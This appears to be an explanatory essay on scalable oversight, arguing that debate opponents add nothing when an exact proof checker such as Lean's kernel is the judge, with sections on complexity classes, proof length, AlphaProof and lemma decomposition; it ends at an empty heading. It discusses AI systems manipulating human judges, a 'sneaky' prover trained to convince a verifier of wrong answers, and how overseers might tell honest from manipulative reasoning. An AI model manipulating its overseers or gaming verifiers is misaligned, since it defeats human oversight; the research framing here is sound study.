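# Debate with an exact proof checker as judge: when an opponent still helps

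## Debate, amplification and proof checkers: the background

Debate, amplification and prover–verifier games are methods of supervising an AI system that is more capable than its judge, which AI safety researchers call scalable oversight. Each lets a weak but trusted judge use the work of a stronger system that the judge has no reason to trust. In most proposals the judge is a person. A proof checker is a program that takes a mathematical statement and a proposed proof, both in a formal language, and reports whether the proof is valid. It is also a weak judge, because it cannot find hard proofs by itself. Using one as the judge changes what the three methods can contribute, because they were mostly designed for human judges, who tire, misread and give way to persuasion.

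### What the judge does in each scheme

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a game in which two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A judge reads the exchange and picks the winner. The game is zero-sum, so one side's gain is the other's loss. In their example, the question is where to go on holiday. One debater says Alaska and the other says Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate follows a single line of objection down to something the judge can settle unaided, so the judge never has to weigh everything there is to know about both places. The method depends on a claim that Irving and colleagues treat as empirical, that lying is harder than refuting a lie in such a game.

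Even here the judge need not be a person. Irving and colleagues point out that AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself, already fits their model, with the rules of Go as judge. A novice who can't assess a single move can still count the score at the end. In their experiment, the judge was an image classifier given only a few pixels of a handwritten digit, and the debaters chose which pixels to reveal. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

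In amplification, the judge combines sub-answers instead of picking a winner. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018), a human expert H breaks a hard question into subquestions, passes each one to a copy of an AI system X, and combines the results into an answer to the whole question. X then learns to predict the answers that this team produces, which makes it a better assistant in the next round. At first, X answers at random and H can manage only easy questions. Later, H does little except coordinate. Christiano and colleagues say a human has to take part because the standard for a good answer exists only in how H splits questions and combines answers.

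Their experiments, however, did not involve a human. A hand-coded algorithm took the role of H on five toy tasks, one of which was to work out where a given item ends up after the same shuffle of 64 items is applied up to 64 times. The system needed tens of thousands of example decompositions, while ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of finished answers. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves open whether people can split up real problems. They also say that producing a training signal is trivial when a program can evaluate the goal automatically, as in Go. A proof checker is such a program, whereas amplification is meant for tasks that lack one.

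In a prover–verifier scheme, the judge either accepts or rejects. Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, trained two neural networks together. The verifier was trained to give the correct answer, and the more powerful prover was trained to get a "yes" whether or not "yes" was right. In one task, the verifier had to decide whether an image contained a blue plus sign. The prover learned to send coordinates, and the verifier learned to accept only if it found a plus at that spot. When the image contained no plus, the prover sent the coordinates of the most convincing patch it could find, and the verifier rejected it.

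Later work applied the idea to language models. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained one model to play two roles on grade-school mathematics problems. It earned reward for convincing a smaller verifier model, with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and incorrect ones in its "sneaky" role. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) extended the framework to any number of provers and rounds, with debate as the special case of two competing provers. They also state an assumption that other work in this area tends to leave implicit, which is that nobody can practically turn the task into a specification that standard formal verification tools could handle. If a formal specification already exists, there is much less reason to train a verifier.

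None of these schemes is a finished method. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), counts debate among the most promising candidates for overseeing very capable models, but finds each of the four debate protocols it names insufficient in some way. It lists systematic human error as an open problem. Human biases recur across occasions and judges, so adding judges does not average them out.

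### The case for a judge that is not a person

A human judge's mistakes are one reason to look for a replacement. Ramana Kumar, then at DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave another in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), which would apply even to quite careful judges. They were concerned about AI systems that contain a model of how people evaluate things, such as an accurate predictor of whether a person will approve of a plan. What people approve of, with limited time and information, is only a proxy for what they want.

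Suppose an AI system designs a transit network for a new city, and the engineers who review the design like it. If the system has no information about how engineers review designs, their approval is decent evidence that the network is good. If the system has a detailed model of its reviewers, the design may appeal to them because of that model, so their approval is weaker evidence. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who prepares by studying past exams. As the student's score rises, it becomes a worse measure of how well they understand the subject. Kumar and Garrabrant call this weakening of evidence a loss of independent audits.

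They worried about bugs as well. A programming error that flips the sign of an objective does less harm when the objective concerns abstract puzzles than when it concerns human preferences. And a system that models people accurately is, in their view, close in design to one that manipulates them. (They add two more speculative worries, that a detailed enough model of a person might itself deserve moral concern, and that modelling agents may produce agent-like parts inside the system.)

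Kumar and Garrabrant list debate and amplification among the approaches that have human modelling in their basic setup. But they suggest that some of the technical results might carry over if a "purely algorithmic, independent system" supplied the feedback instead of a person. The checker inside a proof assistant is a very clear example of such a system. A person may approve an argument because it is good or because it merely looks good, and training for approval rewards both. With a correct checker, the only way to pass is to prove the formal statement, though the checker can't determine whether that statement says what the person who wrote it meant.

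Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that the proposal has a drawback, because much of what people want from AI is hard to specify without reference to people. They give theorem proving as an example. Even if a system solved it completely, it would still be unclear how to get from there to a good future.

Rohin Shah, also of DeepMind, argued the opposing side in a conversation with Garrabrant. He accepted that a system that never learned much about people would find it harder to trick them. But doing without human models also means doing without human oversight of how the system reasons. Shah thought such oversight could make systems much safer and might well be worth the risk. He also argued that how much a system has to know about people depends more on its task than on the source of its feedback. For example, one could use amplification to build a very capable physics system that knows little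 about people. He expected the protection to weaken in highly capable systems, since a system with goals of its own would have reason to learn about people no matter how it was trained.

By then Garrabrant had shifted his argument mainly to monitoring. He thought an overseer could probably tell whether a system is thinking about physics or about people, but would find it far harder to tell whether it is using a model of people honestly or manipulatively. He argued that the two approaches carry different kinds of risk, one of which researchers had neglected, but he did not claim to know which approach is riskier.

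The two have fairly similar views on formal mathematics, because Shah also favoured steering AI towards work that needs little modelling of people. They agreed that debate and amplification lose most of their purpose if a program rewards only results, and Shah compared what remains of debate to AlphaZero's self-play. A proof checker does not fit neatly into this distinction between results and process. It has no access to how a prover found a proof, but it checks every step of the proof itself, so it evaluates more than the final score of a Go game does.

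### How a kernel checks a proof

Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq) are proof assistants, programs in which people and AI systems write formal statements and proofs. A component called the kernel does the final checking. The following theorem is adapted from an example in Lean's tutorial, *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*. It means that if p and q both hold, then q and p both hold.

```
theorem swap_and (p q : Prop)
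    (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
  And.intro (And.right h) (And.left h)
```

Everything before `:=` belongs to the statement, or proposition, which Lean treats as a type. Programmers use types to sort data into kinds, such as whole numbers or text. In Lean, the members of a proposition's type are its proofs. A proof is therefore a term, an expression like the one on the last line, and it is valid exactly when it has the right type.

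The kernel can settle that mechanically. The statement supplies `h`, an assumed proof of "p and q". The rule `And.right` turns a proof of "p and q" into a proof of q, so `And.right h` has type q. Similarly, `And.left h` has type p. `And.intro` takes proofs of two propositions and returns a proof of the two joined by "and", in the order given, so the whole term has type "q and p". The kernel compares this with the type in the statement and accepts the term because the types match. With `And.left h` first and `And.right h` second, the term would have type "p and q", and the kernel would reject it.

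Few people write long proofs in this style. Most use tactics, commands that build the term for them. A component called the elaborator translates what they type into a much simpler core language. According to Lean's language reference, this simplicity allows the kernel to be very small. *Lecture 4 — Introduction to Lean*, a set of university notes, shows how to print the term that a tactic proof produces, which in one small case is `fun f p => f p`.

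This division of labour is called the de Bruijn criterion. *What is the kernel?*, an online guide to Lean's internals, quotes an account by the computer scientist Adam Chlipala, in which a proof assistant may use arbitrarily complicated search procedures, provided that they output a term a small kernel can check. Neither bugs in the search nor bad intentions can then make a bad proof pass, so it doesn't matter whether the term came from a careful mathematician or an untrusted AI system. Bugs in the kernel would matter, but the kernel is small enough that a determined amateur can write an independent one and run the same proofs through it.

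Lean's kernel also treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal. It uses a proof only to establish that the proposition holds, so a debater trained to persuade gains nothing by making its argument more elegant or persuasive.

### Soundness and completeness

A proof checker takes a statement s and a proposed proof π and returns a verdict C(s, π). The checker is sound if C(s, π) is "accept" only when π is a proof of s in the formal system, and complete if C(s, π) is "accept" whenever π is such a proof. An exact checker is both sound and complete.

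Completeness in this sense covers only proofs that somebody has already written. It does not guarantee that every true statement has a proof. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem shows that some arithmetical truths have no proof in any given consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list. An exact checker for such a system can never accept those truths, so the lack of an accepted proof is weak evidence that a statement is false.

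The literature on interactive proofs also uses the word "complete", but for something stronger. Anil and colleagues call a verifier complete if some prover can always convince it of a "yes" when "yes" is the correct answer. This is a condition on claims, and it fails if any true claim lacks a convincing proof. Lean's kernel meets it for the question "does this statement have a proof in Lean?", given a prover with unlimited powers of search, but not for "is this statement of arithmetic true?"

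Interactive proofs also allow for error. Hammond and Adam-Day let the verifier fail to accept a correct claim from an honest prover with probability ε_c, and accept an incorrect claim from any prover with probability ε_s, where ε_c + ε_s < 1. Both probabilities are zero for an exact checker that determines whether a statement has a proof. Trained verifiers fall far short of this. Kirchner and colleagues call perfect soundness and completeness impractical for neural networks, and settle for a verifier that resists a limited range of attacks.

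### P, NP and PSPACE

Complexity theory sorts questions by how the resources a computer needs to answer them grow with the size of the question. A procedure runs in polynomial time if its number of steps is at most some fixed power of the question's size, such as the square or cube. An exponential procedure may double its work with every symbol added.

P is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time. One example is whether the items on a restaurant bill add up to the total. Doubling the length of the bill roughly doubles the work.

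NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" answer has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. One example is whether wedding guests can be seated at ten tables so that no two who have quarrelled share a table. Finding such a seating plan may take a very long search, but anyone who is given one can easily check it against the list of quarrels. The definition doesn't require a certificate for "no" answers, and if no plan exists, there may be no short way to show it.

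PSPACE is the class of questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. An example is whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a limit on the number of turns, such as the turn-limited Go that Irving and colleagues mention. The number of possible games is exponential, but a computer can try them one after another and reuse the same memory each time. The record of one won game would not show that the first player can force a win, since the loser might have blundered. A full demonstration would need a reply to every move the opponent could make.

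In symbols, let H(q, x) be a polynomial-time judge that looks at a question q and a certificate x. An NP question then has the form

∃x H(q, x),

which reads "there is an x that the judge accepts". A PSPACE question has the form

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …),

or "there is a first move such that for every reply there is a further move, and so on, after which the judge accepts". The words "for every" are where an opponent comes in. Irving and colleagues proved that debate with a polynomial-time judge can decide every question in PSPACE, provided that both sides play perfectly. In the comparison that Hammond and Adam-Day draw up, a prover–verifier game with one message from the prover reaches only NP. Every question in P is also in NP, and every question in NP is also in PSPACE. Most researchers believe that the three classes differ, though nobody has proved even that P differs from PSPACE.

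If the checker runs in polynomial time, deciding whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols is an NP problem, with the proof as certificate. Without the length limit, the problem is outside all three classes, because no algorithm can decide it for every statement in a system as expressive as Lean's.

### Finding a proof, writing it down, checking it

Someone has to find a proof, someone has to write it in a form the checker can read, and the checker has to run. A proof can take little work at one of these steps and a prohibitive amount at another.

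The prover has to find the proof, and a kernel does not make the search easier. As is typical of NP problems, the wedding seating plan is hard to find, but it fits on a sheet of paper and takes minutes to check.

Writing out a proof takes work of its own, even for a prover that already knows why the statement is true. According to Lean's tutorial, fully detailed axiomatic proofs are so complicated that the computer has to fill in as much as possible. Lean proofs also refer to earlier lemmas by name instead of copying out their proofs, and *Lecture 4 — Introduction to Lean* credits this with making a library of 283,000 theorems feasible. Length alone can also be an obstacle. For example, a complete winning strategy for a board game, written out reply by reply, can be exponentially long even though each entry is trivial.

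A similar drawback appears where no formal language is involved. When Kirchner and colleagues trained a model only to get school mathematics right, it was highly accurate, but people found its solutions hard to evaluate. Training it to write solutions that a small verifier could check kept them readable but made the model less accurate, a loss they call a legibility tax. To reduce this loss, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) uses a fixed solver to find the answer and a separate translator to rewrite the solution in checkable form. The rewritten solution must end with the solver's answer.

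The time and memory the judge needs to check a proof often grow with the proof's length, but even a short proof can take a lot of both, because Lean's kernel can carry out computations while it compares types. For example, the claim that a certain program prints 7 after a billion steps can have a one-line proof that relies on the kernel running the program. The kernel then has to work through the billion steps, so a judge with one minute of computing time cannot use that proof.

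## When one submitted proof settles the question

Suppose that one AI system, A, claims that a formal statement S has a proof, and another, B, denies it. They can exchange as many messages as they like, but the judge is an exact checker that checks only for a proof, so B has nothing useful to do.

### The collapse argument

Fix a statement S, a length limit n and an exact checker C. During the exchange, A may submit one string π. A wins if π has at most n symbols and C(S, π) is "accept". Otherwise B wins.

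*Proposition.* Whatever B says, A can win if and only if S has a valid proof of at most n symbols.

*Proof.* Suppose that S has such a proof. A submits it. The checker is complete, so it accepts, and A wins regardless of B's messages. Now suppose that S has no such proof. Anything A submits is either too long, in which case the rule excludes it, or not a valid proof of S, in which case the checker rejects it because it is sound. A therefore loses, even if B stays silent. ∎

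Let q be the statement together with the limit, x what A submits, y everything B says, and H the judge. A can win if ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y). Here H does not depend on y, so the condition reduces to ∃x H(q, x). Extra rounds do not change this, because B's moves drop out in the same way.

Each half of the proof uses one property of the checker. If the checker sometimes accepted invalid proofs, A could win with one, and B could help by pointing out the bad step. The argument also holds only if the judge reads all of π, since A could otherwise hide an invalid step in the unread part.

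The proposition concerns what A can do in principle, but a real prover may miss a proof that exists. B's messages might then affect the result, for instance by mentioning a useful lemma. But B wins only if A fails, so it has an incentive to withhold useful lemmas. During training, B can earn more reward only by learning to distract A, and A can avoid being distracted by ignoring B. A developer who wants hints for A should get them from a system that shares A's reward.

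### Debates with one statement

Irving and colleagues classify debates by the number of statements the judge hears, and match each number to a complexity class and a way of training AI systems. With no statements, the judge works out the answer alone. This covers the questions in P and corresponds to supervised learning, in which a model imitates answers that the judge can already produce. With one statement, a model searches for an x that the judge will accept. This covers NP and corresponds to single-agent reinforcement learning, in which the model learns by trial and error from the judge's verdicts. With two statements, A has to find an x that the judge will accept whatever the opponent's reply y. This covers Σ₂P, a class that contains NP and is probably larger.

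Under the rule above, a debate of any length belongs with the one-statement games. Irving and colleagues assume their models have unlimited computing power, so NP describes the questions the reward can settle, and a trained system may not manage to answer all of them.

The collapse depends on the question as well as the checker. Suppose A claims instead that the *shortest* proof of S has exactly n symbols, and submits a proof of that length, which the checker accepts. If a shorter proof exists, B can win by submitting it. The checker is unchanged, but B's reply now matters because A is also claiming that no shorter proof exists, and a valid n-symbol proof does not establish that.

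### Two jobs for an opponent

Besides helping a judge decide harder questions, an opponent can expose dishonest arguments that would fool the judge, as the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski describes in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*. The complexity results assume a judge who has little time but makes no mistakes, while Demski's judge also has blind spots. A single statement may not let such a judge decide even the questions in NP, because a system trying to win will say whatever exploits a blind spot, true or not. Further rounds then serve to correct the judge's mistakes, and may not help with harder questions at all.

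In Demski's example, a person uses an AI system to plan a short route through a list of cities. Anyone can add up the distances, but this person approves every route the system calls "democratic" or "peaceful" without doing so. The person already has enough computing power to check the total, so an opponent helps only by pointing out that nobody has checked it. Demski assumes that people can correct such errors once someone explains them well enough.

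Rohin Shah objected that one statement is again enough for NP if the judge may answer "I don't know". He also doubted that anyone had meant the complexity analogy to cover judges who can't carry out a check reliably. Demski agreed that a person could verify literal travelling-salesman routes. But he thought people become very easy to manipulate once questions get even slightly messier, and that an analogy with a perfect judge reveals little about those cases.

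When a kernel reads a complete formal proof, neither of the opponent's jobs remains. The proof is already a certificate, so extra rounds add no power to decide whether S has a proof. Persuasive wording does not affect the kernel, because it checks every step. Rejecting π is like Shah's "I don't know" in that it shows only that π is not a proof of S and leaves open whether another string is.

A kernel also avoids a difficulty that Demski and Shah never fully resolved. Demski's version of debate assumes that every dishonest argument has a "defeater", an explanation of why it is bad. But honest arguments might have convincing replies too. Shah argued that if every argument has a reply that sways the judge, no scoring rule can make honesty the only stable way to play, and Demski largely agreed. Among formal proofs, only the invalid ones have an effective reply. The kernel detects any step that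 breaks a rule without B's help, and nothing B says can make it reject a valid proof.

### A proof for each side

A more even-handed rule lets both sides submit proofs. A tries to prove S, B tries to prove not-S, and the checker checks both attempts. Neither proof replies to the other, so A and B can search separately without exchanging messages. The proposition applies to each search, so A can produce an accepted proof exactly when S has one within the limit, and B can do so exactly when not-S has one.

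If the axioms are consistent, S and not-S cannot both have proofs, so at most one debater can succeed, either A by proving S or B by proving not-S. Either proof would settle the question, so once the judge accepts one, it needs no submission from the other side.

If two contradictory statements both have proofs, the axioms are inconsistent. In standard logic a contradiction implies everything, so the checker would accept a proof of any statement, and its verdicts would be worthless. This can happen even if the checker has no bugs. The judge should then withdraw the axioms rather than decide which proof is more convincing.

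If neither statement has a proof within the limit, the judge should declare a draw. Under the one-sided rule, B would win by default, even though A's failure to produce a proof does not show that S is false.

### When neither side produces a proof

A draw has several possible causes, and the checker's output does not show which one occurred. S may be neither provable nor refutable from the axioms. A proof of S or of not-S may exist but exceed the length limit. Or a short enough proof may exist, but the prover looking for it did not find it.

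Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that any useful system of axioms leaves some statements with neither a proof nor a refutation. His paper, *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Principia Mathematica and Related Systems*, begins with the observation that mathematicians had formalised large parts of their subject, so that proofs could follow "a few mechanical rules". Proof checkers exist because proofs can be formalised in this way. If S is one of the statements that can be neither proved nor refuted, a longer limit or a better prover makes no difference. Only new axioms could end the draw, and somebody would have to decide whether to accept them.

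Alan Turing proved something different, and said so in a passage that *godels lost letter* (2009) quotes. He showed that no machine can determine, for every formula of first-order logic, whether it is provable. The same holds for richer systems, so the judge has no general test for whether the axioms leave S open. With such a test, the judge could first check whether the axioms settle S and, if they do, search through all possible strings until it found a proof of S or of not-S. This procedure would decide provability, which no machine can do.

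Even when a proof exists, it may be far too long to write down. *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs* (Buss, 2021) surveys results about sentences of the form "this system has no proof of a contradiction with n or fewer symbols". If the system is consistent, every such sentence is true, and the system can prove it. But Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that, for some fixed ε > 0, every proof of it has more than n^ε symbols. Pudlák later raised the bound to roughly n/(log n)². For n = 10¹⁰⁰, writing the sentence takes a few hundred binary digits for n, plus some fixed text. Its shortest proof has at least about 10⁹⁵ symbols, up to a constant factor, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

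The argument is a bounded version of Gödel's. Let φ be a sentence that means "φ has no short proof in this system". If φ had a short proof, the system could prove that fact by computation. It would then prove both φ and not-φ, which a consistent system cannot do. So φ is true and has no short proof. The system also has a fairly short proof that φ follows from the sentence about contradictions, so a short proof of that sentence would give a short proof of φ.

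Proof length also depends on the axioms. In 1936 Gödel announced, without publishing a proof, that moving up one order of arithmetic (for example, from reasoning about numbers to reasoning about sets of numbers) makes some proofs enormously shorter. According to Buss, no computable function of a proof's length in the stronger system bounds the length of the shortest proof of the same statement in the weaker one. A statement that ends in a draw under one set of axioms might have a one-page proof under another.

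Failing to find a proof of S is a different kind of evidence from a refutation. Anyone with a checker can confirm a refutation without knowing who found it or how hard they looked. What a failed search implies about S depends on how likely the prover was to find a proof if one existed, so interpreting it requires knowledge of the prover. Shah argued in his exchange with Demski that, under optimal play, a challenger's failure to do better shows that nothing better is available. A prover that played optimally would find every proof within the limit, so its failure to find one would be conclusive, but no existing prover comes close to optimal play.

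### Why the search stays hard

Removing B does not make A's task easier. In the question "does S have a proof of at most n symbols?", n is written in unary, as a row of n strokes, so the proof is not vastly longer than the question. In ordinary digits, a limit of a billion takes only ten characters, and a proof of a billion symbols would be too long to count as a certificate under the definition of NP.

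In this form the question is NP-complete for suitable formal systems, meaning that it belongs to NP and that a polynomial-time method for answering it would yield one for every other question in NP. The wedding seating problem shows why. The claim "there is a seating plan that separates everyone who has quarrelled" can be written as a formal statement. Anyone who has a plan can turn it into a fairly short proof by listing the tables and checking each quarrelling pair. If no plan exists, the statement is false, and a system with true axioms contains no proof of it. So a fast way to tell whether a short proof exists would also quickly solve the seating problem, which is NP-complete. The question is NP-complete even in propositional logic, which deals only with "and", "or", "not" and similar connectives.

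B has a harder task. To support a claim that S has *no* proof within the limit, B must rule out every string up to that length, and nobody knows a general way to do this with a short certificate.

Gödel asked how hard this search is in a letter to John von Neumann dated 20 March 1956. He imagined a machine that decides whether a formula F has a proof of n symbols. He let φ(n) be the number of steps that the best such machine needs for the hardest F, and asked how fast φ(n) grows. The letter resurfaced in 1988, according to Computational Complexity's *Kurt Gödel (1906-1978)* (2006). Urquhart (2010), in *Von Neumann, Gödel and complexity theory*, writes that the letter can be seen as the first formulation of the question whether P equals NP.

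Gödel saw that if φ(n) grew only in proportion to n or n², a machine could entirely replace a mathematician's work on yes-or-no questions, apart from the choice of axioms. The mathematician could pick an n so large that, if the machine found no proof, there would be no point in thinking further about the problem. Such a machine would also remove much of the uncertainty about draws, because finding nothing would establish that no proof of up to n symbols exists, whereas a prover that gives up after a while doesn't establish this.

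Gödel thought this was quite possible. Existing methods seemed unable to prove more than his lower bound, that φ(n) grows at least in proportion to n, and other problems had shown similarly large savings over trial and error. Buss later proved the lower bound, but it only rules out machines that take far fewer than n steps, while trying every string takes exponentially many.

Most researchers now expect Gödel's machine to be impossible, but no one has proved it. Buss argues informally that mathematical discovery is inherently hard for people and computers, even working together, and that some of this difficulty appears in questions about proofs of moderate length. If he is right, no method can answer all such questions quickly. Recent progress in automated proving is only weak evidence against his view, because the systems find particular proofs after a lot of computation, whereas Gödel's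 machine would have to handle every formula.

Researchers sometimes base hardness claims on a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that the best algorithms for a standard NP-complete problem need exponential time. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that OpenAI announced in October 2026 that it had disproved this hypothesis, and released the AI system's output for experts to examine. Even if the disproof holds up, it does not show that P equals NP, because an algorithm can be faster than exponential time without running in polynomial time.

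### AlphaProof: searching for proofs with a kernel as judge

NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, and a prover can still do well on problems that mathematicians care about. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues at Google DeepMind built one called AlphaProof, which they describe in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (2025). It is modelled on AlphaZero but works in Lean instead of on a game board. A position is the list of assumptions and goals that Lean displays partway through a proof, and a move is a tactic, typed as text. AlphaProof loses one point for each tactic, which encourages short proofs. An attempt ends when Lean accepts a complete proof or the computing budget runs out. A neural network with 3 billion parameters suggests tactics and estimates how many steps remain, and a tree search uses both to choose what to try next.

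Hubert and colleagues compare theorem proving to a single-player game, and they changed AlphaZero's search accordingly. Unlike a Go player, who has to commit to a move before the opponent replies, AlphaProof keeps one search tree for the whole attempt and can return to any branch. When a tactic splits a goal into several subgoals, the search still turns to the one that looks hardest, as an opponent would. But it also has to prove all the others, whereas a debate follows a single line.

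AlphaProof's training began with 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, followed by about 300,000 examples of human proof steps from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. For the main phase, a language model translated about 1 million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million formal statements. Many translations were wrong, but this did little harm, because AlphaProof can still try to prove or disprove a mistranslated statement, and the kernel checks the attempt just as reliably.

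For each attempt, the training system randomly assigned AlphaProof either to prove the statement or to disprove it, so one system played both sides of the two-sided game. An attempt could end in a proof, a disproof or a timeout. Hubert and colleagues trained the network only on proofs and disproofs, and never counted a timeout as evidence that a statement was false. After a timeout, the next attempt got a larger budget, up to a cap, although statements that stayed unsolved lost priority.

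The disproof mechanism is also a small example of inconsistent axioms. To turn a goal into its negation, the software uses a private axiom that derives any statement α from "α implies false". If α is "false", the axiom yields a contradiction, so a prover that could use it freely could prove anything. Every finished proof therefore goes through a separate run of Lean and a check that it uses only Lean's three standard axioms, which would catch a proof that exploited the private one.

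Hubert and colleagues tested AlphaProof on three sets of problems that experts had formalised: school competition problems from the miniF2F benchmark, past non-geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), and problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates. They measured compute budgets in time on a TPU, Google's AI chip. With the two largest budgets, AlphaProof also generated hundreds of thousands of variants of a problem, such as simpler cases and generalisations, and trained on them before returning to the original.

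| Average budget per problem | miniF2F | IMO | Putnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU-hours | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU-days, with variants | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU-days, with variants | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The best earlier system in their comparison solved 5.3% of the same Putnam problems. However, AlphaProof's performance varied by subject. With the largest budget, it solved 75.7% of the IMO number theory problems but only 20.3% of the combinatorics problems. It also required a lot of compute. The central training phase took about 80,000 TPU-days, and translating the problems took another 100,000.

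At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including one that only five contestants solved, and took two to three days on each. Together with AlphaGeometry 2, which solved the geometry problem, it scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. Some of the problems asked for an answer as well as a proof, so a language model proposed hundreds of candidate answers. AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones, and nobody had to weigh arguments for and against them. AlphaProof did not solve the two combinatorics problems, even though both have proofs.

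Results like these can be used to estimate how much a failed search lowers the probability that a statement is true. Suppose a statement is equally likely to be true or false, and that if true it is about as hard to prove as the IMO problems in the table. AlphaProof searches for 12 TPU-hours and finds no proof. It would miss 56.3% of true statements this hard, so the probability that the statement is true falls only from 50% to 36%. For a statement as easy as those in miniF2F, the same failure would lower the probability to about 2%. The estimate is only as reliable as the guess about the statement's difficulty, and open research problems provide little basis for that guess.

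### Formal provers in late 2026

Later systems solve nearly all the problems in some of these benchmarks. In July 2026 the French company Mistral released Leanstral 1.5, a free model for writing Lean proofs. The Decoder's *Mistral's open-source Leanstral 1.5 aces formal math benchmarks* reports that, by Mistral's own figures, the model solves every problem in miniF2F and 587 of the 672 in PutnamBench, or 87%. A closed system called Aleph Prover does better on PutnamBench. These scores are only roughly comparable with AlphaProof's, which covers only a held-out part of PutnamBench. On a harder set of doctoral-level algebra problems, Leanstral scores 34%.

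Provers have also moved well beyond competition problems. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had developed it with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof has about 17 million lines, too many for any person to check, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes. A day later, the Mathlib Initiative and the organisation that develops Lean certified both the statement and the proof after running the proof through several independent checkers, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

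The collapse argument describes this case well. The proof was accepted even though no critic had gone through its reasoning and, as the Oxford mathematician James Maynard remarked in International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), nobody yet fully understands it. The case also suggests that the length limit n can now be very large before reading the whole proof becomes the obstacle.

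The search combined human and AI work. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar result in a simpler setting. That proof relies on a technique from calculus that does not work for whole numbers. Alpöge says that he found a substitute, a chain of transformations, and that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. He admits that he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude contributed and that his summary of them might make no sense, but his summary does not affect whether the kernel accepts the proof.

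## Amplification and prover–verifier training with a fixed checker

A debate opponent has no role when the judge is an exact checker, but amplification and prover–verifier training can still help a prover find proofs. Researchers designed both methods mainly to make answers trustworthy, though, and an exact checker already does that for formal statements.

### From sub-answers to lemmas

In amplification, the expert H splits up a question and must trust the AI system X's answer to each part. If the question is whether a theorem T has a proof, the parts can be lemmas, and X can return a proof of each lemma instead of a bare answer. H then contributes a proof sketch, meaning a proof of T that assumes the lemmas.

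In Lean, such a sketch amounts to a function from proofs of the lemmas to a proof of T. The kernel can check the sketch, the proof of each lemma, and the complete proof, so it doesn't matter who wrote the sketch. The original scheme of Christiano and colleagues depends on a trusted H, but here H can be an untrusted language model.

The checks also stop errors from building up. Suppose H splits a question into three parts, then splits each part into three, and so on for five levels, which gives 243 questions at the bottom. If X answers each one correctly 99% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, all 243 answers are correct only about 9% of the time. Some of the mistakes may be harmless, but H has no way to find them. With lemmas, the same error rate means that two or three of the 243 proofs fail the check. The checker identifies which ones failed, so the system can retry those and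 keep the rest.

### A theorem split into three lemmas, one of them false

The product of any four consecutive whole numbers is divisible by 24. For example, 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 = 360 = 15 × 24. A prover might argue that the product is divisible by 4 and by 6, and that 4 × 6 = 24. As a Lean sketch, the argument looks like this:

```
theorem four_in_a_row (n : Int) :
    24 ∣ n * (n+1) * (n+2) * (n+3) := by
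  have L1 : 4 ∣ n * (n+1) * (n+2) * (n+3) := sorry
  have L2 : 6 ∣ n * (n+1) * (n+2) * (n+3) := sorry
  have L3 : ∀ m : Int, 4 ∣ m → 6 ∣ m → 24 ∣ m := sorry
  exact L3 _ L1 L2
```

The symbol `∣` means "divides", and `sorry` is a placeholder that Lean accepts as a proof of any statement. The last line applies L3 to the product, using L1 and L2. Lean accepts the sketch but warns that it contains `sorry`. The theorem now follows from the three lemmas, which are still unproved.

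L1 is true because one of any four consecutive numbers is a multiple of 4. L2 is true because the factors include an even number and a multiple of 3. L3 is false, since 12 is divisible by both 4 and 6 but not by 24. The prover can fill the first two placeholders but not the third, so there is no finished proof for the kernel to accept.

How soon the prover detects this depends on what it searches for. If it only looks for a proof of L3, it uses up its budget and can't distinguish a false lemma from a hard one. If it also tries to disprove L3, as AlphaProof would, it can refute the lemma with m = 12 and then look for a different split. One that works is to show that the product is divisible by 3 and by 8. It is divisible by 8 because two of the four numbers are even and one of those is a multiple of 4. Since 3 and 8 have no common factor, a number divisible by both is divisible by 24.

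Without a checker, X could easily answer "yes" to L3, which resembles the correct rule for 3 and 8. H would then reach a true conclusion by a bad argument. On another question, the same mistake would lead H to conclude that 24 divides 12.

### The 2018 experiments

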